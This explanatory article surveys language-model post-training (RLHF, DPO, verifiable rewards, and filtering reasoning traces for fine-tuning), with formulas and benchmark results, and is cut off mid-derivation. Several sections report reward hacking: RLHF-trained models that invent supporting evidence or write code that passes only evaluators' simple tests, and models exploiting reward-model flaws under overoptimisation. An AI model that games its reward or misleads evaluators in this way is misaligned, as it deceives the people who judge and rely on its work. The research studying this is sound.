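# Training language models on selected reasoning traces, and how it compares with RLHF for capability

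## What post-training is and what changed between 2022 and 2026

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they feed it an enormous body of writing and adjust it until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because a likely continuation of a request is often not an answer to it. Fortune (2022) gave an example from GPT-3, the model OpenAI was then selling access to. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well continue with similar phrases instead of an explanation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following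 a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves and solves tasks. The term came from OpenAI and became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk by a researcher who has worked on several openly documented models. Lambert includes three optimisation methods under the term: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

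Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token prediction task as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by another model, and train the model to predict those responses.

In preference tuning, people compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a second network, called a reward model, to score new responses roughly as people would. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

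Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Tülu 3 team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Lambert illustrates the difference with two prompts in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*. An explanation of opportunity cost has no definitive right answer, so scoring it requires learned preferences about clarity and completeness, whereas a function that returns Fibonacci numbers can be tested by checking that it gives 55 for the tenth. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but "verifiable" covers more, since many different programs can pass the same test.

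### One problem, with and without a trace

Lambert's *Lecture 5* shows how a reasoning model differs from an ordinary chat model by asking for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The chat model responds directly, listing 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and giving their sum as 77. The reasoning model first writes a separate passage, set off by markers. In it, the model works upwards from 2, rules out 4 because it is 2 × 2, and adds the primes one at a time, with running totals of 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and 77. It then gives the same answer, 77.

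That passage is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It makes little difference to a sum this easy, but on harder problems a trace can run to thousands of tokens, which gives the model room to try an approach, check it and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a trace in which the model stops partway through some algebra, writes "Wait, wait" and goes back over its steps.

The verifier in the prime-number example checks only the final number. It gives a reward of 1 for an answer of 77 and 0 for anything else, so a trace that contains a faulty step but still ends on 77 gets the same reward as a sound one.

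### Pass rates and benchmarks

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The pass rate on a problem is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Averaged over a whole test, this gives pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy with a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If n samples contain c correct ones, the standard estimate is

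$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 4 correct answers among 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k matters for any claim about capability. Training can raise pass@1 by making a model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, without changing pass@k at a large k. Pass@k also requires someone who can recognise the right answer among the k samples, so developers often report the result of a majority vote as well, which picks the most common answer without an answer key.

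Four benchmarks come up again and again in comparisons of post-training methods:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number.
- LiveCodeBench collects recent programming-contest problems and runs the model's code against tests.
- IFEval measures whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword.
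- AlpacaEval consists of open-ended requests; in its second version, a judge model compares each response with one from a reference model and corrects for length.

AIME, LiveCodeBench and IFEval use verifiers to score answers, while AlpacaEval approximates human preference. A method is likely to look best on benchmarks that measure the same kind of signal it trains on.

### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

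The canonical early recipe is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3 in three steps: SFT on demonstrations by contractors, fitting a reward model to their comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. By 2024 recipes had many more stages. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe six rounds of sampling, filtering, SFT and DPO for Meta's Llama 3, and a sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR for Tülu 3. In January 2025 DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central to training its model R1. A preparatory version, R1-Zero, was trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for correctness and format. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training (86.7% with a majority vote). In 2026 several developers began to train separate specialists for mathematics,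 coding and other domains and then merge them into one model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026), presented this pattern. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) records that DeepSeek-V4 followed with more than ten teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve. The pattern is common but not universal. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of it for Kimi K2.5, and MAI-Thinking-1 merges its specialists by SFT on their traces.

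Post-training used more compute as the number of stages grew. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put the compute and data for training InstructGPT at less than 2% of what pretraining had used, and suggested that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert cites estimates from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that, for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of all compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. These are an outside firm's figures, with the later quarters estimated, and they measure shares of all compute rather than a ratio to pretraining, but the growth is still clear.

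### Signal, data and update

Short histories of these years often combine several changes. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) sums up 2022 as "RLHF + PPO" and 2025 as "RLVR + GRPO". PPO and GRPO are both reinforcement learning algorithms; GRPO scores each sampled response against the others for the same prompt. Both can be used with different kinds of reward. The Tülu 3 team ran PPO with a verifier, and other researchers have run GRPO with a reward model trained on human preferences.

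Post-training methods differ in three ways that are useful to consider separately. The training signal can come from human preference or from checking whether answers are correct. The model can train on short answers or long reasoning traces. It can learn by imitating selected examples or by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

Developers can train a model to write long reasoning traces without using a verifier. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares the objectives of RLHF and RLVR. RLHF maximises the average score that a reward model gives to answers produced directly from the prompt. RLVR, as developers usually practise it, has the model write a trace before answering and maximises how often the answer matches a known correct one. Moving from RLHF to RLVR therefore changes both the reward and whether the model writes a trace. To separate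 these changes, Bhaskar and colleagues had the model write a long trace, then scored its answer with a reward model trained on human preferences.

Researchers can also keep the training signal fixed and vary whether the model writes a trace. For each of their models, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a second version with the same reward model and algorithm but no trace. Of the two versions trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the one with traces scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and the one without scored 45.6. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, made the same kind of comparison with a verifier instead of a reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise, once with a trace and once with a system prompt that forced it to answer immediately, and changed nothing else.

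The benefit of training with traces depended on the task. Yu and colleagues measured whether cutting a trace short changed the model's answer, and whether an outside model could recover the answer from the trace alone. On tasks where both measures were low, the direct-answer version scored 0.053 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Where at least one was high, the version trained with traces scored 0.18 higher. The experiment used a small model on narrow tasks, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to larger systems, but it shows that a model can improve under RLVR without a reasoning trace.

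*Llama 2* (2023) describes two ways to update a model using reward models trained on human preferences. In the early rounds, Meta's team used only rejection sampling. They sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it much as in SFT. Later they added PPO on top. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team again used a reward model as a filter, typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt and keeping the best one for SFT, so human preferences guided which responses the model was trained to imitate.

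With two options on each question there are eight possible combinations, and six of them have appeared above or are standard practice.

| Example | Source of signal | Trained on | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final step | human preference | short answers | reinforcement learning |
| *Llama 2*, early rounds | human preference | short answers | imitation |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | human preference | long traces | reinforcement learning |
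| Yu and colleagues, direct answers | checked correctness | short answers | reinforcement learning |
| R1-Zero | checked correctness | long traces | reinforcement learning |
| SFT on traces with verified answers | checked correctness | long traces | imitation |

The merged models of 2026 do not fit this grid well. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but it learns to match a specialist teacher's token probabilities at every position, which is closer to imitation. The immediate signal comes from the teacher, although preferences or verifiers may have shaped that teacher earlier, and Xiaomi's team adds a verifiable reward. The Solar Open 2 developers say they did not simply fine-tune on text from the teachers because a student trained that way gets no guidance in situations that result from its own mistakes. Lambert calls the sharp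 distinction between RLHF and RLVR "pedagogical" and rare in practice, because developers now mix verifiers with rubrics and other rewards.

RLHF names a source of signal and a method of update, whereas a reasoning trace is a kind of data, so adopting traces does not in itself replace RLHF. A model can even learn to write traces from human preferences. Preference training also continued after verifiers arrived. In December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described RLVR as a new major stage "to add to this mix" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and Lambert writes that reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". For example, R1's last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek-AI added preference-based rewards only for the final 400, having found that more steps with them could lead the model to exploit the reward model's flaws. The comparisons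 behind the helpfulness reward came from an earlier DeepSeek model, so that part of the training relied much less on human judgment.

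## How training on human preferences works and what it adds to capability

RLHF begins with comparisons because people usually find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time. To save money, the team usually assigned each comparison to only one contractor, so many disagreements went undetected.

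### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model converts these comparisons into scores. It is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest that the higher-scoring response is more likely to win. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

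$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. The loss is large when the model scores a pair in the wrong order, and each update then moves the two scores towards the right one. Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so a reward has no natural zero, and the InstructGPT team shifted the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

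To test how well such scores carry over to new people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The contractors agreed with each other at close to the same rate.

### The objective and its optimum

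In the last step, developers adjust the language model $\pi$ to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the new model writes. It is zero when the new model behaves identically to the starting model, and it grows as the new model writes text that the starting model would rarely write. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on responses similar to the starting model's, and its scores are less reliable for responses unlike those. The penalty also helps prevent the model from producing only a single high-scoring answer. PPO optimizes the objective by sampling responses,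 scoring them and making the better ones more likely.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for their own method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means the two sides are equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the starting model with its responses reweighted. If one response has reward $r_1$ and another has a lower reward $r_2$, the odds of the first against the second go up by a factor of $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. A response with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero.

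The formula only weakly limits RLHF to what the starting model could already do. InstructGPT was trained with $\beta = 0.02$, so a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. At that setting, the optimum could make a response nearly certain even if the starting model would almost never write it. The practical limit is sampling, because PPO learns only from responses the model produces. The InstructGPT runs used 256,000 of them, so training can reach a very rare response only through a series of more likely ones.

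DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to express the reward through the two models' probabilities. The reward equals a score $s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves a loss on the language model itself:

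$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO needs much less compute because it doesn't sample from the model during training, but in its basic form it uses a fixed set of comparisons, not the model's latest responses. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

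### When raters prefer a fluent wrong proof

Suppose a user asks for a proof that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$. In 60% of attempts, the starting model gives a valid but clumsily worded proof. It factorises the expression into $(n-1)n(n+1)$ and states that any three consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. In the other 40%, it writes a neatly laid-out induction with a faulty step. Going from $n$ to $n+1$ adds $3n^2 + 3n$, and the model writes that this sum is a multiple of 6 because both terms are multiples of 3. The sum is always a multiple of 6, but the reason given doesn't prove it, since 3 and 6 are both multiples of 3 and add up to 9, which is not a multiple of 6.

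If eight out of ten raters prefer the induction, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, higher than the alternative. The table shows the optimum at two strengths of the KL penalty, both for this case and for the opposite one, in which eight out of ten raters notice the error.

| | Starting model | Most raters miss the error, β = 1 | Most raters miss the error, β = 0.5 | Most raters notice the error, β = 1 |
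|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 60% | 27% | 9% | 86% |
| Flawed induction | 40% | 73% | 91% | 14% |

The same procedure can make the model much better or much worse at proofs, depending on what the raters notice. The reward model receives no label for correctness, so it learns to reward whatever distinguished the preferred responses, such as a tidy layout or a confident tone, and may do so on other prompts too. DPO has the same optimum, so it would reinforce the same features. A verifier that only compared final answers would not help here, since both responses end with the same true statement.

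In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF raised the share of answers they approved by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points and the share of programs by 14.3 points, but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers they accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and by a similar amount with one trained on general chat preferences. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

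The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model produced code that failed in general but passed the few simple tests that evaluators usually wrote. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a preference model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for what the evaluators checked. A weak verifier can therefore cause the same problem as a hurried rater. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the size of the effect may be quite different for larger models or for experts with more time.

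### What the first large models gained and lost

InstructGPT did much better than GPT-3 on human preference, the measure it was trained on. Contractors preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Some of the improvement was in accuracy as well as manner. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

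Public benchmarks gave a more mixed picture. The table has the scores of the largest models when the prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
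| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". In tests with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even raising the KL penalty coefficient to 100 times its default did not restore the scores. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better and hardly affected the contractors' preferences, so the final InstructGPT models were trained this way. Even so, translation scores stayed below GPT-3's, as did the SQuADv2 score without worked examples in the prompt (59.9 against 64.3). The preference reward may not have caused all of the losses, since the separately trained SFT model also scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and HellaSwag.

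Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models of several sizes with RLHF and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. The small models got clearly worse, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question and stayed level when it also contained worked examples. RLHF on ordinary conversation even improved the programming scores of models that had already had extra training on code, which they attributed to better instruction following.

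HellaSwag scores fell under OpenAI's plain RLHF but rose for Anthropic's larger models, so the choice of benchmarks alone does not explain why the two studies disagree. Among other differences in training, Anthropic had no SFT stage on human demonstrations and used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI used 6 billion. Anthropic's results are still informative, because if a gain disappears once the base model sees a few examples of the task, the training has probably made an existing ability easier to reach and added little that is new.

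The exam results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fit that reading. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on GPT-4 before and after RLHF, and the average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, with AP Chemistry up from 58.3% to 71.7% and AP Microeconomics down from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of these tests are short, so a few questions can change the score a lot, and the mixture of rises and falls looks more like noise than like a gain in some subjects at the expense of others.

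OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability", which is fair for this test, but the format helped the base model. Every prompt included solved questions with explanations, so the model only had to continue the pattern, and it wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of asking them probably favoured the post-trained model, which could follow instructions. That ability is much of what makes a model useful to someone who simply types a request.

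### Over-optimising the reward

The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that trains against it for long enough will start to exploit its errors. Measuring this with human raters would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to score its outputs throughout.

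The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the small model kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

for reinforcement learning and for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of $n$ responses. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then used it to predict the outcome for $n$ up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than a good fit after the fact.

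Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve but did not lead to a better one, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings. Well-behaved, independent random errors would make the real gains smaller than the gains in the reward model's score, but would never turn those gains into losses. The gold score did fall, so the model must have found responses that the small reward model misjudged more systematically.

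Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the analysis to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements instead of the gold score, and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them well. It is less clear how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but did not find an explicit law for it.

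Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people, but Bai and colleagues found a related effect with human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised against only one. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one being optimised against gave higher scores than the other. Developers therefore have to limit how far they optimise against a preference reward, as DeepSeek-AI did in R1's last round of training. A sound verifier does not impose the same limit, which is one reason reinforcement learning on checkable problems can continue for much longer.

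### Preference rewards in MAI-Thinking-1

The *MAI-Thinking-1* technical report (June 2026) describes how Microsoft AI combines human preferences with other signals. Microsoft AI trained one of the three specialist models behind MAI-Thinking-1 with separate reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety, using three sources of reward.

- **A reward model** learned only from human preference data. It differs from the Bradley-Terry version in reading several responses side by side and giving each a score from 1 to 5. Scores for later responses were noisier, so the team rotated the order until each response had been first once, and used the probability of a 5 as the reward.
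- **AI judges** are language models that grade responses against written instructions. The team can change these instructions quickly, without collecting new human data. For factual questions, a judge compares the response with a reference answer, and the reward is highest for a confident correct answer, neutral for declining to answer and lowest for a confident error.
- **Verifiable rewards** cover instructions that a program can check, such as a limit of ten words. They also penalise responses of unusual length, because the AI judges tended to favour longer ones.

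Microsoft AI found the verifiable rewards less prone to exploitation than the other two. The team combined all three using two priority rules rather than adding them together, because the rewards use different scales and, in a sum, a high score for style could make up for a dangerous answer. Under the first rule, a less important reward counts only when all the sampled responses to a prompt tie on the more important one. For example, when a user asks for a single paragraph, general quality decides between the responses only if they follow that instruction equally well. Under the second, a response that breaks the safety policy gets the minimum reward, however good it is otherwise.

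An audit shows that the preference score could not have enforced the policy by itself, so the gate was necessary. Among responses that broke the policy, 87.8% still received a score of 3 or more from the reward model, and its expected safety score correlated at only about 0.3 with whether a response complied. As with the fluent wrong proof, a model that has learned what people like in a response can easily overlook a different kind of fault. The 87.8% is not an error rate for the whole system, because it doesn't measure how common violations were or how many acceptable responses scored 3 or more. A model could satisfy the gate by refusing everything, so the safety judges also penalise needless refusals. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects in the same reward.

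The published training objective has no KL penalty towards the starting model. It is a variant of GRPO that limits how much the model gains from any single update, so the simple optimum of the 2022 recipe no longer exactly describes the goal of this training. The trade-off with capability remains, though. During a final, lighter round of reinforcement learning for safety, refusals and style, performance on complex reasoning tasks slowly declined unless the team kept some science, mathematics and coding problems in the mixture and allowed long responses. OpenAI had similarly mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training.

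Microsoft AI also had professional raters compare its finished model with two Anthropic models on 1,276 everyday tasks. Microsoft's model won 49% of comparisons and lost 45% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and won 43% and lost 52% against the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its advantage over Sonnet came from conciseness and style, while the two were about equal on factual accuracy and completeness. Because the raters compared whole models from different companies, the results cannot isolate the effect of the preference rewards, but conciseness and style are qualities that those rewards and the style judges were meant to improve.

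## How reasoning traces are sampled, filtered and trained on

When a program can check the answers, developers can improve a language model without a reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm. They sample several traces for each problem, throw away those that end in a wrong answer, and run ordinary SFT on the rest. The full loop has six steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample N traces for each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
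3. Score every trace, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Select the traces to keep.
5. Fine-tune a model on them.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new model, and stop when results on held-out problems no longer improve.

In *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert compares two ways of selecting responses in step 4, using five prompts with four scored responses each. Picking the best response to each prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.76. Picking the best five responses overall raises the average to 0.78, but keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, where the model did worst. With a verifier, all correct traces score 1, so developers keep either all of them or a limited number per prompt.

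The loop also works where answers can be partly right. In *Do not be greedy, THINK TWICE*, Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract structured records of events from news articles. They sampled 64 traces per document, scored each trace by its record's overlap with a human annotation, and fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring traces. They repeated this until the best scores stopped rising.

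### Four early versions

Researchers developed the main variants in 2022 and 2023 on models far weaker than today's. The scores are outdated, but the differences between the methods still matter.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and a few worked examples. The model wrote one trace per question. If its answer was wrong, the researchers showed it the right one, asked for a trace leading to that answer, and trained the model on the new trace with the hint removed. The model reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test with five choices per question. It scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, and 68.8% with the same procedure but no hints.

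In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) replaced the answer check with a reward model trained on human preferences and kept the best of up to 32 responses to each prompt. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way had an average reward of 2.294 on held-out prompts, against 2.077 with PPO. The comparison somewhat favours RAFT, because memory limits forced the team to update only a small set of added weights when running PPO.

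Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They sampled 100 traces per problem, checked the answers, ran every calculation in Python, and kept one correct trace for each distinct list of equations. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 35.9% when trained on human-written solutions, 41.7% with this method, and 49.3% when they pooled traces from several models. The variety of correct traces mattered more than their number. A 33-billion-parameter model solved the training problems in 89 of 100 attempts but gained nothing from the method, and its attempts contained fewer than three different solutions per problem, compared with more than five for the smaller models.

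*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the loop called ReST-EM to larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family, and harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, three rounds gave 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many traces per problem gave 40.3%. The trained model also had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, and its lead was typically largest at k = 1. On APPS, however, a programming benchmark with about a third as many training problems, the second round lowered the test score even though accuracy on the training problems was still rising.

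| Method | Samples per prompt | Kept for training | Model fine-tuned in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, and another with a hint after a failure | correct answers | original model |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 | the response with the highest reward | latest model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 100 | correct answers and calculations, one per list of equations | original model, one round only |
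| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | correct answers, at most 10 per problem | original model |

Whether each round fine-tunes the original model or the latest one (the last column) affects how well the training carries over to other tasks. Singh and colleagues tried both options on programming problems. The two gave similar scores on APPS, but fine-tuning the original model did much better on HumanEval, a programming test that was not part of the training.

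### What filtering does to the distribution

Write $\pi(z \mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes trace $z$ in response to prompt $x$, and $p$ for its pass rate on that prompt. Let $c(z)$ be 1 if the trace ends in a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The traces that survive the filter follow the distribution

$$q(z \mid x) = \frac{c(z)\,\pi(z \mid x)}{p}$$

which is the model's own distribution conditioned on success. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, by algebra in 30% and by trial and error in 10%. After filtering, algebra makes up 75% of the traces and trial and error 25%. The failures are gone, but the ratio between the two successful methods is still three to one. The filter therefore has no preference for the more elegant or more reliable method.

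In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepting or rejecting each draw so that the accepted ones exactly follow a distribution that is harder to sample. Keeping every correct trace fits that definition. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many language-model papers use the same name for picking the best of n responses, which generally produces a different distribution.

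The filter multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, $1/p$, so the KL divergence from the original model is simple to work out:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{\pi(z \mid x)}\right] = \log \frac{1}{p} = -\log p$$

Keeping only the traces that reach a correct answer gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The divergence is 0.11 at a pass rate of 0.9, 1.61 at 0.2 and 4.61 at 0.01. No other distribution that always gives a correct answer is as close to the original model. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the RLHF optimum approaches this same distribution as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

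Singh and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on about 5,000 MATH problems, one with a human-written solution to each problem and the other with one of the model's own correct solutions. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better. The researchers suggest this may be because those solutions are more like the text the model already tends to write.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that SFT on the surviving traces minimises $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. A perfect fit would raise the pass rate to 100% in one round on every training problem the model had ever solved. Actual training uses only a few traces per problem and stops well before a perfect fit. Developers also care mainly about new problems, which the formula doesn't cover.

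Partial progress towards $q$ comes with a guarantee. For any model $\pi_\theta$ with pass rate $p_\theta$,

$$\log p_\theta \;\geq\; -\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

and the two sides are equal for the model that wrote the traces. Training that brings $\pi_\theta$ closer to $q$ on a problem therefore cannot leave the pass rate on that problem lower than it was at the start. This argument is an instance of expectation-maximisation, the "EM" in ReST-EM: sampling and filtering construct $q$, and fine-tuning fits the model to it.

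Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that for decisions made in sequence, exact imitation of successes never lowers performance, and the relative improvement equals the size of the change in behaviour under a suitable measure. If a whole trace is treated as a single decision, both equal $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Performance on a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 can therefore improve by only 11%, and the filter hardly changes the model's behaviour on that problem. Tasks with random outcomes, such as those that use a tool that sometimes fails, may need many rounds. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that repeating the update leads to an optimal policy for a broad class of such tasks.

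### One step of imitation as reinforcement learning

The pass rate is the sum of $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ over all correct traces. Its gradient, $\nabla p$, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise it fastest. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, two identities follow:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c(z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

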